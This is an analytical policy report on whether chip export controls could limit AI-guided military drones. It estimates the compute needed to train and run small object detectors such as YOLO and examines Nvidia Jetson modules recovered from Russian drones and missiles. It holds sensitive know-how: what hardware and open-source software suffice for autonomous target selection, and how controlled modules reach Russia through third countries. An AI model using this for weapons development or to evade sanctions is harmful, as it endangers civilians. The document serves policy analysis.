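| Minimum AI processor for Microsoft's "Copilot+" laptops | 40 | 320 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 100 (sparse) | 400 |
| Tesla's driving chip of 2019 (two per car) | 72 | 576 |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V laptop chip, all units | 120 | 960 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 gaming card | 242 (sparse) | 968 |
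| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 (sparse) | 1,100 |

The drone modules' scores are mixed in with those of the consumer products, so no single threshold separates the two groups. A threshold of 400 would cover the Orin NX, but also the Tesla, the Intel laptop and a fairly cheap gaming card. A threshold of 160, low enough to cover the Orin Nano, would cover everything in the table. The phone and the minimum laptop processor would probably score higher than shown, because their ratings count only one processing unit and the legal formula adds up all those on a chip.

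A threshold of about 1,000 would be less disruptive because it would leave out most phones and many laptops. It would cover the AGX Orin and Thor, faster gaming cards and the computers in some newer cars, but not the Orin NX. Whether it would be useful depends on how much computing power a weapon needs, and the V-Bat suggests that a military drone can operate with less than the threshold.

Any fixed threshold at this level would also cover more products every year. Apple rated the neural engine in its phones at 0.6 trillion operations a second in 2017 and 35 trillion in 2023. The two figures may be for different numerical precisions, but that could not explain such a large increase. A threshold that excluded every phone when a government adopted it might include most new ones a few years later. Raising it to keep phones exempt would also exempt better drone modules, which improve for the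 same reasons.

Agencies enforce chip thresholds by licensing shipments, as Gupta and Reddie point out. This is practical when there are few shipments and each is worth a lot. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to receive about 100 more applications a year under its January 2026 rule. Manufacturers sell over a billion smartphones a year. Licensing the phones alone would take a hundred thousand licences a year, even if each licence covered ten thousand phones.

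A narrower rule could exempt phones, cars and laptops by name, but a drone builder could still buy the same chips separately or take them out of used devices. Alternatively, the government could reverse the logic of Note 2 and apply a low threshold only to modules designed or marketed for robots and drones. This seems to me the most workable version of a lower threshold, and it has a precedent in 3A090, whose lower thresholds apply only to chips meant for data centers. But the control would cover modules for delivery robots and farm machinery as well as munitions, and a maker could avoid it by selling the same board as an industrial camera computer.

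### Rules that depend on the destination

The United States has had a much lower threshold since October 2022. The Commerce Department's original text for entry 3A991.p covers chips that perform 8 TOPS or more and do not fall under a stricter entry. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 64, low enough to include every product in the table.

The entry's broad definition causes little trouble because it restricts exports to few destinations. Its general licence requirement rests on anti-terrorism grounds, which apply to a handful of countries such as North Korea. An exporter can send the same chip to most of the world without a licence.

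Distributors generally list finished Jetson modules under a different entry, 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. Many electronic products contain encryption, for example to check that their software is genuine, and this can determine their classification even when buyers want them for unrelated reasons. Like 3A991.p, this entry leaves ordinary civilian trade almost unrestricted.

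An exporter who knows that a product under either entry is going to a military user in China needs a licence. A Chinese robotics company can normally buy the module without one. The rule on military users therefore fills part of the gap that the threshold leaves for China, but it works only if the exporter knows, or ought to know, who the buyer is and what the buyer does.

The restriction on exports to Russia is nearly total. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send Russia any product with an entry on the Commerce Control List, which includes all these codes, 3A991 and 5A992 among them. Its policy is to refuse most applications. The rule also covers many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so assembling a module in Asia does not take it outside US jurisdiction. A weapons maker could not lawfully use any of the rule's narrow exceptions.

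The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also jointly maintain the Common High Priority List, a list of fifty customs codes for the goods they most want to keep from Russia's arms industry. Integrated circuits are in its top tier. Customs codes classify products by type, regardless of speed, so the code for processors covers a one-dollar controller as well as a data center chip. The list is mainly a guide for exporters, banks and customs officers, and the prohibitions are in each government's own regulations. EU law, for instance, requires exporters of these goods to forbid resale to Russia in many of their contracts.

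A Jetson module found in a Russian drone was therefore diverted, unless it was exported before the restrictions began or under one of the exceptions. Exporting it to Russia already requires a licence, whatever its TPP, so the unlicensed shipment is already illegal and lowering the 3A090 threshold from 4,800 to 100 would not change that.

A lower threshold could still help indirectly. Diverted goods normally pass through a third country, and an exporter can usually ship a Jetson there today without a licence. If the threshold were low enough and the worldwide licence requirement were in force, the exporter would have to apply for that first shipment too, and officials could examine the buyer. The government could make the same check with much less burden by requiring licences for high-priority goods only when they are shipped to the countries through which they tend to reach Russia. Under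 either rule, though, the application names the first buyer, and a distributor who plans to resell the modules has every reason to make that buyer look plausible.

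## How much computing onboard autonomy needs

Whether a lower threshold could cover drone software depends on how much computing the software needs. The computing needed to find objects in a picture is easy to estimate because developers publish the size of their models, but it is much harder to estimate how much computing makes a weapon useful.

### Training a detector

YOLOv8n is the smallest version of a free, general-purpose object detector from 2023. It is a reasonable example because the Kyiv Independent's October 2025 investigation *AI drones in Ukraine* names YOLOv8 among the open-source software behind much of Ukraine's drone vision. The model needs 8.7 billion operations to process one image of 640 by 640 pixels, according to a table from its maker, Ultralytics, reproduced by DagsHub.

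Training takes about three times as many operations per image. The model first produces its output, as it would in use. The computer then works backward through the layers to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work again. COCO, the usual public training set, has 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes. With 300 passes through the set, the total is

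8.7 × 10⁹ × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ is about 11 million times higher.

The number of passes is the least certain input. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) says standard recipes need roughly 600 passes for competitive accuracy, which would double the total. Newer models also start from more data. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* describes 150 passes over a larger collection, Objects365, followed by further training on COCO. Ultralytics puts Objects365 at about 2 million images. The table applies the same formula to the smallest and largest current models and leaves out the COCO stage.

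| Detector | Operations per image | Training assumed | Total operations | EU threshold is higher by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 8.7 billion | 300 passes over COCO | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 11 million |
| YOLOv8n | 8.7 billion | 600 passes over COCO | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 million |
| YOLO26n (smallest) | 5.5 billion | 150 passes over Objects365 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 million |
| YOLO26x (largest) | 194.4 billion | 150 passes over Objects365 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 57,000 |

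The YOLO26 totals could be somewhat too low, because the models carry an extra branch during training that the developers remove afterwards. They could also be too high, if Ultralytics used an edition of Objects365 that was smaller than the full release. Neither error would matter much, because the totals are so far below the threshold. Training even the largest model takes slightly less computing than one A100 chip can do in a week at full speed. A developer who trained the smallest model a thousand times to find the best settings would use 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is 1/2,000 of the EU's threshold.

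Fine-tuning a public model takes even less computing. Training YOLO26n to recognize new kinds of object with 100 passes over 10,000 pictures would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics card rated at 10¹⁴ operations a second could do this in under three minutes at full speed, or in about half an hour at a tenth of that speed. A training threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover coursework in an undergraduate computer vision class.

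### Running the detector

YOLOv8n needs 8.7 × 10⁹ operations per image, so at 30 images a second it needs 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations a second, or 0.26 TOPS. YOLO26n needs 0.17 TOPS at the same rate. The Jetson Orin NX has a dense rating of 50 TOPS, so on paper either model would use less than 1 percent of its capacity.

Real processors do much worse than this arithmetic suggests. The first three rows below come from *Edge AI on the Battlefield* (2026), published in the newsletter The Observation Post. Their figures are rough because the newsletter does not trace them to particular tests. The speeds in the Jetson rows come from the SDG-Track and Drexel experiments, which used other detectors. Prices are what the makers charged at or soon after launch, except the Orin Nano's, which is from 2024.

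| Processor | Rated TOPS | Power | Images a second | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer | none given | 8 W | 2 | $60–80 |
| Google Coral accelerator | 4 | 2 W, without its host computer | 8–10 | $60 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L accelerator | 13 | 12 W | 30 | $70 more than the Pi |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 20 (dense) | 7–15 W | 50 | $249 (developer kit) |
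| Jetson Orin NX | 50 (dense) | 10–25 W | 48, with tracking | about $600 |

The Hailo chip, from an Israeli company, processes 30 images a second with YOLOv8n. At that rate it does 0.26 TOPS of useful work, or 2 percent of its rated 13 TOPS. The Coral also runs at about 2 percent of its rating. Processors spend much of their time waiting for memory, and part of the time for each frame is spent decoding and resizing the picture. An estimate based only on operation counts would therefore put the necessary rating about fifty times too low.

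Even so, 13 TOPS is very little. It corresponds to a TPP of about 100, less than any phone, laptop or car chip in the earlier comparison. The Coral's 4 TOPS would fall below even the 8 TOPS threshold that the United States set in 2022 for its most loosely controlled chips. If a detector of this size is enough for a useful weapon, no chip threshold could cover the weapons without also covering ordinary electronics.

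The amount of computing needed is also falling. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv8* reports that on a standard processor with no AI accelerator, the time per image fell from 80.4 milliseconds for YOLOv8n to 38.9 for YOLO26n, or from 12 images a second to 26. The newer model is also more accurate. The test machine was an Intel server, which a small drone could not carry, but the saving came from the software, so some of it should apply to smaller chips.

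These models also do not depend on Nvidia. Jocher and colleagues list 19 formats into which a user can convert a YOLO26 model, including formats for chips from Google, the American company Qualcomm and the Chinese company Rockchip. Some chips lack an operation that the newest version uses to avoid drawing several boxes around one object, so the software uses an older method that takes an extra step. Someone denied a Jetson would lose time and perhaps some speed, but would not have to develop a new detector.

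### What a small computer gives up

Developers usually score detectors by mean average precision on COCO. The score combines how many objects the model finds, how many false boxes it draws and how closely the boxes fit. A model that scores 40 can find more than 40 percent of the objects, because a loosely fitting box counts as a failure in the stricter parts of the test.

In 2023 Miller and Lohn compared the smallest and largest YOLOv7 models, which scored 38.7 and about 57. The smallest used one-sixtieth as many calculations and was the only one of the two that could run on a small drone. According to Ultralytics, today's smallest and largest YOLO26 models score 40.9 and 57.5. Choosing the smallest model therefore lowers the score by nearly as much as it did three years ago.

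However, a drone no longer has to use the smallest model. At 30 images a second, YOLO26x would need 5.8 TOPS, which is 12 percent of the Orin NX's dense rating. Large models also tend to use more of a chip's rated capacity. On Nvidia's T4, a data center card, YOLO26x does 35 times as much arithmetic per image as YOLO26n but takes only 7 times as long. An Orin NX could probably run YOLO26x, perhaps at a reduced frame rate, and a builder who wanted a cheaper module could choose one of the three sizes between YOLO26n and YOLO26x.

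Low image resolution is harder to compensate for, because doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the calculations. Better training can help a detector find some of the small, distant objects it would otherwise miss at low resolution. During training, a detector lays grids over the image and learns from the grid points that fall inside each labelled object. Jocher and colleagues explain that a very small object may contain no grid points, so a detector trained with older methods learns nothing from it. YOLO26's training procedure enlarges such objects when it chooses the grid points, but uses their true outline for everything else. This adds no computation in flight, though it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

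The weight and power limits that keep data center chips off small drones matter much less for a module. A one-kilogram quadcopter needs something like 150 watts to hover, so adding a 12-watt computer would shorten its flight by about 7 percent, before counting the computer's weight. Engineers used to avoid even this loss by processing data off the drone. *New Paper* (Blakley, 2023) describes a 320-gram commercial drone that carried a 26-gram wearable device and sent its images to a nearby server. The platform cost less than $800, and the drone could follow a target and fly around obstacles, but only with a working radio link.

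A drone's processor slows down when it gets hot or the battery runs low, and the time it takes over each image starts to vary, according to *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers two metres in a tenth of a second, so a late result can steer it toward where an object used to be. Vision software based on neural networks rarely comes with a guaranteed maximum running time, and the delays tend to occur when the drone has the least margin for error. Average speeds like those in the table do not show these delays.

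Other errors have little to do with the processor. A Kyiv Independent reporter watched a test in western Ukraine in which a cheap attack drone, the D4, had to find a parked car using pictures taken by a V-Bat. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and reached the car. Shadows and tree lines can also make the software lose its target if it follows a patch of pixels without recognising what the patch shows. Miller and Lohn cite a test in which detectors did 40 to 45 percent worse on pictures chosen to resemble the real world than on other benchmarks.

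Clutter matters more when software searches for a target than when it follows one that a person has marked. Butler and colleagues point out that an error rate of 0.1 percent, harmless in a program that recommends films, could be catastrophic in flight control. At 30 images a second, an error in one image out of a thousand would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Requiring the same detection in several consecutive images removes most random errors, but it does not help against a rock that looks like a truck from every angle or a decoy built to look right in every image. A larger model could use finer differences between a decoy and a real target if the camera captured them. A thermal camera or a second viewpoint might help more than a faster chip.

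### Was hardware the barrier?

The Kyiv Independent concluded that full autonomy was "well out of reach" and likely to remain so, mainly because a small drone cannot carry enough computing power. It contrasted the drone's computer with the data centers behind ChatGPT. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, said that even Tesla, with its enormous resources, had not produced a self-driving car that people could be sure of.

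The article's examples only partly support this diagnosis. A chatbot uses far more computing power than a detector, so ChatGPT is a poor comparison for drones. The Tesla example is better, but the car still has trouble despite carrying a much bigger battery and computer than a quadcopter, which suggests that computing power is not the whole problem. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that most of Ukraine's training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. A model trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The footage lacks the detail needed for these distinctions, and a faster processor would not add it.

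The article also quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, who thought one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but saw no sign of "massive deployment". His assessment has proved more accurate than the article's general conclusion.

One such demonstration had already taken place, if its organiser is right. The account comes from a New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine about a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’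 drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He described ten quadcopters that flew to the front line and then switched to an autonomous "Terminator mode". Human pilots inspected the area afterwards using drones and found a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

All these reports rely on the account of Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal notes that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and thinks Ukraine should change its rules, which prohibit full autonomy in the final choice of target. His claim that "we know everything will be dead" also makes the result sound more impressive than it is. Nobody has published how many of the ten drones attacked something, how many targets they missed or what they would have done if a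 civilian had been there. The test treated everything in the area as a target, so the drones did not have to perform the task that Bondar calls unsolved. The test provides some evidence that a quadcopter can carry enough computing to find and attack people without help, but none that it can choose among them.

Events since October 2025 have weakened the newspaper's verdict further. In September 2025 Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. A year later, six of seven manufacturers passed Ukraine's test of hitting moving targets, though a person chose the target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators think software chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

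Butler and colleagues now say that small processors can run AI efficiently on civilian drones, and that hardware is outpacing the software and systems needed to operate safely at scale. That gap would be a smaller obstacle for an army that accepts more mistakes than a delivery company does. The physical limits on a drone's computer still affect how well autonomy works, but they no longer seem enough to prevent its use.

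### The measured hit rates

Azhnyuk said that in preliminary results from one brigade, his modules raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, which is close to the estimates already quoted. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* gives a wider range for his company's TFL-1 module, of two to five times as many successful missions for a 10 to 20 percent increase in the drone's cost.

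These figures come from the seller, which gave neither the number of flights nor a comparison group. The brigade's pilots may have gained experience in the meantime, or saved the new modules for easier targets. But the module would be worth buying even at the bottom of the range, because twice as many hits for 20 percent more money per drone lowers the cost of each hit by 40 percent. The figures also cover only terminal guidance, so they don't include an error rate for software that chooses targets itself.

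### What large computers add before the flight

Export controls on data center chips could still affect drones if large-scale computing produced much better small models. Large computers could help produce these models through distillation, simulation and automatic labelling of training pictures.

The clearest measurement of the effect of more training data comes from a 2019 paper cited by Ultralytics. A detector first trained on Objects365 scored 42.0 on COCO, against 36.4 for one first trained on ImageNet, whose labels mostly name what is in a picture without marking where it is. That 5.6-point gain is a third of the current gap between the smallest and largest YOLO26 models. But the gain came from better-suited labels, and training the smallest current model on Objects365 takes only about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The labelling probably cost more than the training, since Objects365 contains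 some 30 million boxes.

Automatic labelling could reduce that expense. Jocher and colleagues noticed that people had left many objects in their training pictures unmarked, although a trained detector could find them reliably. They used its detections to add missing labels to the training data for YOLOE-26, a version of the detector that looks for whatever a user describes in words. The labeller was a small model, so the method did not require a data center. A much larger model could presumably label harder pictures, but it would still need to have learned what the object looks like, and camouflaged military vehicles are rare in public photographs.

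YOLOE-26 also depends on large models, though less directly. It processes the user's words with MobileCLIP2, a compact program that Apple researchers trained partly by distillation from larger ones. Training those larger models took a lot of computing power, but Apple has published MobileCLIP2, so anyone who downloads it benefits from that computing without buying data center chips. Export controls could only have an effect here if they stopped the large models from being trained or the small ones from being published.

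Methods spread in the same way. To train YOLO26, Ultralytics adapted Muon, an optimizer (a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters) used to train large language models. Muon had roughly doubled the efficiency of that training compared with a common alternative. YOLO26 scores 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than its predecessor at each size, but it also includes several other changes, so the gain can't be attributed to Muon alone and Muon's share of it is unclear.

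The main doubt about simulation is whether its results carry over to the real world. Butler and colleagues warn that a group of drones that coordinates well in simulation may oscillate or get stuck in real flight. They recommend mixing simulated data with real data and updating the simulation with measurements from actual flights. More computing would allow more simulated flights, but it would not show programmers how an opponent's new decoy looks through a wet lens.

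Miller and Lohn doubt that private object-detection models are much better than public ones, because so many academics work on the problem. This suggests that the best-equipped developers have only a small advantage. Miller and Lohn also warn that an opponent without the most powerful data center chips may still compete on the battlefield. Their comparison predates the newest large models that work with both images and text, so the advantage may have grown since. A fair test would train the same small detector with and without help from a very large model, then compare the two versions on military images that neither had seen. Until someone runs such a test, large-scale computing is best regarded as something that may improve drone software but has not been shown to be necessary for it.

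### From the test bench to combat

A bench test can establish that a processor is fast enough for a particular detector. If a $70 accelerator runs YOLOv8n at 30 images a second, nobody needs a more powerful one to do the same. Turning this into a statement about combat requires several further steps. The drone has to reach the area, find a target, identify it correctly, keep following it and do damage on arrival. If each of these five steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole mission would succeed at a rate of

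0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. Raising identification alone to 95 percent would increase this to 62 percent. A better processor may therefore make a visible difference on a benchmark and very little at the front, where weather or a weak explosive charge can waste the improvement.

Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it would be in use. COCO tests detectors on single photographs, while a drone approaching an object gets many views of it as it grows larger in the picture, and can miss it in one frame and still detect it in another. COCO scores are also averaged over 80 categories, including toothbrushes and giraffes, which makes them a poor guide to how well a model would do if it only had to recognise trucks.

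The most important difference between a benchmark and combat is that an enemy adapts. Soldiers who have lost vehicles to a new guidance system start to hide them, cover them or put decoys beside them, so a hit rate measured one month may not hold the next. Ukraine's test over two kilometres, against a moving target on a range, comes closer to combat than any set of photographs, but it did not include an opponent who had studied the drone.

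To measure how much the processor affects a drone's performance, an army would have to fly the same drone with a weaker and a stronger processor against the same kinds of target, and count strikes on the wrong targets as well as misses. The results would show how much controls on chips could reduce the performance of an enemy's drones, but the army would have little reason to publish them.

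## What recovered drones and missiles show

Russia does not publish its weapon designs, but thousands of its weapons have come down in Ukraine, many in pieces large enough to study. This wreckage is the most direct evidence of which processors Russian builders install. It is much weaker evidence of what those processors do in flight, and it seldom shows whether software or a person chose the target.

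### How investigators examine a wreck

An investigator starts with the markings. Most chips and modules carry the maker's name and a part number, which can identify the product even if the rest of the board has burned. Many also carry a date code, commonly four digits for the year and week of manufacture, so 2512 would mean the twelfth week of 2025. A part can't be sold before it is made, so the code can show that it was sold after a ban. A serial number identifies the individual unit, and the manufacturer may be able to use it to name the first buyer. The investigator then has to ask that buyer where the part went next.

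Defence Blog's *Ukraine provides evidence of Western tech in Russian weapons* describes a file that Ukraine gave to American officials. The file covered reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan-10 and included photographs, serial numbers, countries of origin and manufacturers' names for parts of the navigation and targeting systems.

Markings on a recovered processor identify only the hardware. If a camera is wired to the processor, the processor probably handled images, but it could have done so to navigate, follow a target or compress video for a pilot. To find out which program it ran, investigators have to copy its memory, and encryption can make the copy useless. If the memory isn't encrypted, they may find stored maps, the object detector's parameters and a list of the categories it can recognise, and they can test the detector on pictures. These tests and files would show what the software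 could do, but investigators would still need a flight log to establish what it did.

### The early collectors and the Lancet

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends investigators to war zones to photograph weapon parts and then asks the manufacturers to trace them. In 2022 it found the same foreign components in several kinds of advanced Russian weapon. That year the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. RUSI counted at least 450 different foreign-made components in them, most from American companies.

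Ukraine also built a public database of foreign components found in Russian weapons. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) compiled the data and identified the companies that supplied the components. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the military intelligence agency, now publishes this material on its War & Sanctions portal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Products of over 250 Western companies repeatedly found in Russian weapons* summarises a study of such components by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute and an international working group on sanctions.

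Most of these components were ordinary electronics, such as memory chips and navigation receivers. The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, was an early example of a recovered weapon with a processor suited to AI. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* (2023), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, describes a Jetson TX2 module among the drone's parts.

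Nvidia introduced the TX2 in 2017 and rated it at about 1.3 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 21. Even the US threshold of 8 TOPS does not cover it. The TX2 had been on sale for five years before the invasion, so finding one in a Lancet does not by itself show that anyone broke sanctions. An investigator would also need its date of manufacture or a record of its sale.

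### The V2U

The V2U is a small propeller-driven attack drone that Russian crews launch from a catapult. Ukraine's military intelligence published findings on the drone on 9 June 2025, after Russia had used it in the Sumy region for about four months. The agency described the drone's key feature as an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

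Investigators found a Jetson Orin module on a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop. The board connects the module to cameras, storage and power. Hubina and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, from a Ukrainian military news site, gives the board's model number as A203, but Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) gives A603. Both are small boards that take modules the size of the Orin Nano or Orin NX, so the discrepancy hardly affects how powerful the computer could be, though it would matter to someone asking Leetop who bought the board.

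The agency inferred from the drone's other parts how it navigates. It has only one satellite navigation module, which suggests that its designers expected jamming. It also has a good camera and a 128-gigabyte drive, which would suit navigation by stored terrain images. Long War Journal adds that a downward-facing laser sensor may help it match the shape of the terrain.

The claim about target selection is harder to infer from the parts, and the agency's wording varies. SMG Conferences, a defence events company, quotes a version from the portal in which the V2U can detect and recognise objects, with "automatic targeting possible". A pilot can also control the drone over the mobile phone network, using its onboard modem and Ukrainian SIM card. The hardware would therefore also suit a weapon whose pilot confirms every target.

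Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2U drones, described an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. They formed a circle before diving at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people near a market. Their wings had different colours, which Beskrestnov thought helped them recognise one another.

Long War Journal points out that if the drones chose those targets themselves, either the software could not reliably tell civilian vehicles from military ones or someone had programmed it to attack both. But an observer on the ground cannot see whether a distant pilot is involved. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) was sceptical of both sides' AI drones a week before the V2U findings appeared. The parts list established that Russia had put a capable computer in a mass-produced drone, but it did not resolve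 those doubts about what the software could do.

### The MS001 Shahed

In the same month, Ukrainian forces shot down an unusual Shahed in the Sumy region. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia also builds as the Geran-2. Ordinary versions fly to coordinates the crew enters before launch. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the drone shot down in Sumy, numbered MS001, had an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer.

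The portal's entry, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the computer more exactly as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit. Nvidia sells this kit to students, hobbyists and engineers who want to test the module before designing a product around it. A weapon builder who uses the kit may still be experimenting, or may find it easier to buy than the bare module.

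Several news reports on MS001 appeared within days, but they were not independent of one another. The Ukrainian outlet Gwara Media took the statement that the module "allows automatic targeting via machine vision" from Militarnyi, which had relied on photographs from a Telegram channel. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* used an analysis supplied by military intelligence. Ukranews' *Russia launches "white Shaheds" into Ukraine* repeated an Associated Press report that drone hunters had found the camera, computing platform and radio control module while collecting debris.

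The radio equipment makes it less certain what the computer does. An operator with a video link could steer the drone all the way or hand over to the computer for terminal guidance, and the computer might also help the drone navigate. Without the software, the parts are consistent with all three possibilities.

Investigators also had to infer where MS001 came from. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* says that military intelligence based its judgement on the body material, the design and the layout of the electronics. Gwara Media reports that a serial number in Latin letters and a four-element antenna from Tallysman, a Canadian company, also pointed to Iran. Russian-built Shaheds usually have Russian anti-jamming antennas. If Iran did build MS001, the Nvidia kit may have been smuggled to Iran and never shipped to Russia as a separate part. An investigator looking only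 for shipments to Russian buyers would then miss it.

### The S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026 Ukraine announced that it had found a Jetson in a larger weapon, the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. This is more cautious than the agency's statement about the V2U, and it fits the evidence better, because the Jetson could be there only for scene-matching navigation, which the Tomahawk also uses.

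The module was badly burned but its markings survived, according to Xpert.Digital, a consultancy's blog. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matches the code TE980M-A1 to a Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales there in 2022, and released this version a year later, according to OODA Loop, a technology news service. The Insider, an exiled Russian investigative outlet, reports that the markings also give a manufacturing date of March 2025.

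Given that date, a Russian company could not have bought the module before the war and stored it, so the module almost certainly reached the missile through diversion.

The announcement identifies only the Jetson as a part of the S-71M. That update to the portal covered 35 parts from several weapons, including pieces of a radar-seeking sensor from a Geran-2, a Chinese camera from a jet-powered Geran-4 and parts of the seeker of a Kinzhal missile. OODA Loop misreads the announcement when it reports that the S-71M contained some 35 components that should have been subject to export controls.

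The four weapons can be placed on the scale that US export rules use. The figures assume the modules' original ratings.

| Weapon | Processor | Approximate TPP | Share of 4,800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lancet | Jetson TX2 | 21 | 0.4% |
| V2U | Jetson Orin, exact version not given | 400 or less | 8% or less |
| MS001 Shahed | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | 160 | 3% |
| S-71M | Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 400 | 8% |

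A threshold of 480, one tenth of the present one, would still have missed all of them. The S-71M is a cruise missile, with more room and electrical power than a quadcopter. Its designers could have fitted a bigger computer, but they used a module that also fits in a small drone. Perhaps they needed no more than that, or perhaps they could not get enough of anything better.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

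On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. One exploded nearby and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believed software had chosen the drone's final target. *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone*, published by Meduza, another Russian outlet in exile, sets out their reasons.

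The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing model that a pilot normally flies by video link. The Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. A drone can also receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but the cable and its spool would normally leave traces in the wreckage, and Meduza mentions none.

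The missing antenna suggests that no person was steering at the end, but it does not show that the drone was choosing a target, since an ordinary Shahed can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The evidence for target selection comes from the computer. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules in the drones, and Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted. The experts found terrain images on it, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

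According to The Insider, these included propane tanks. The investigators think operators sent the drone to that particular gas station and that it selected a target there itself during the final approach. It then failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* likewise describes it hitting a wall before reaching the tanks.

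On this account, people made the most important choices. They picked the gas station, and someone had earlier decided that the detector should be trained to recognise propane tanks. The software then picked a tank there. This still meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because no operator intervened between the selection and the attack. But finding a tank at a gas station is easier than searching a city for targets, and much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian. The tanks do not move or hide, and the detector would have had to search only a small area.

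The three people who died were near the point where the drone crashed on its way to its target, and the software had not selected them. A person who orders an attack on propane tanks at a gas station can expect to kill people there whether or not the drone hits a building, so the miss does little to reduce the operators' responsibility. It does matter when judging the technology, because the detector may have worked as intended while the drone failed to sense or steer around an obstacle that a pilot might have avoided.

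Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The deaths are not in doubt. Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped Molniyas and photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both modules were Jetson Orins. It told the newspaper that it did not sell them in Russia, that resellers offered them widely and that it could not track each device after a sale. Nvidia is based outside Ukraine and has no obvious reason to want the identification to be true.

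But the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claims that this drone carried a Jetson and that its memory held the list of targets come from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. Nvidia's statement and the photographs do not show what the software did. If Ukraine gave an independent laboratory a copy of the memory, the laboratory could check much more by running the detector on pictures of the gas station and looking for a log of the flight.

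Some accounts of the strike are more definite than the evidence allows. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, states that the drone struck the gas station and calls the case one of the first "confirmed" examples of AI-driven killing without human oversight. But the drone reportedly missed the station, and the account depends heavily on one side's investigators.

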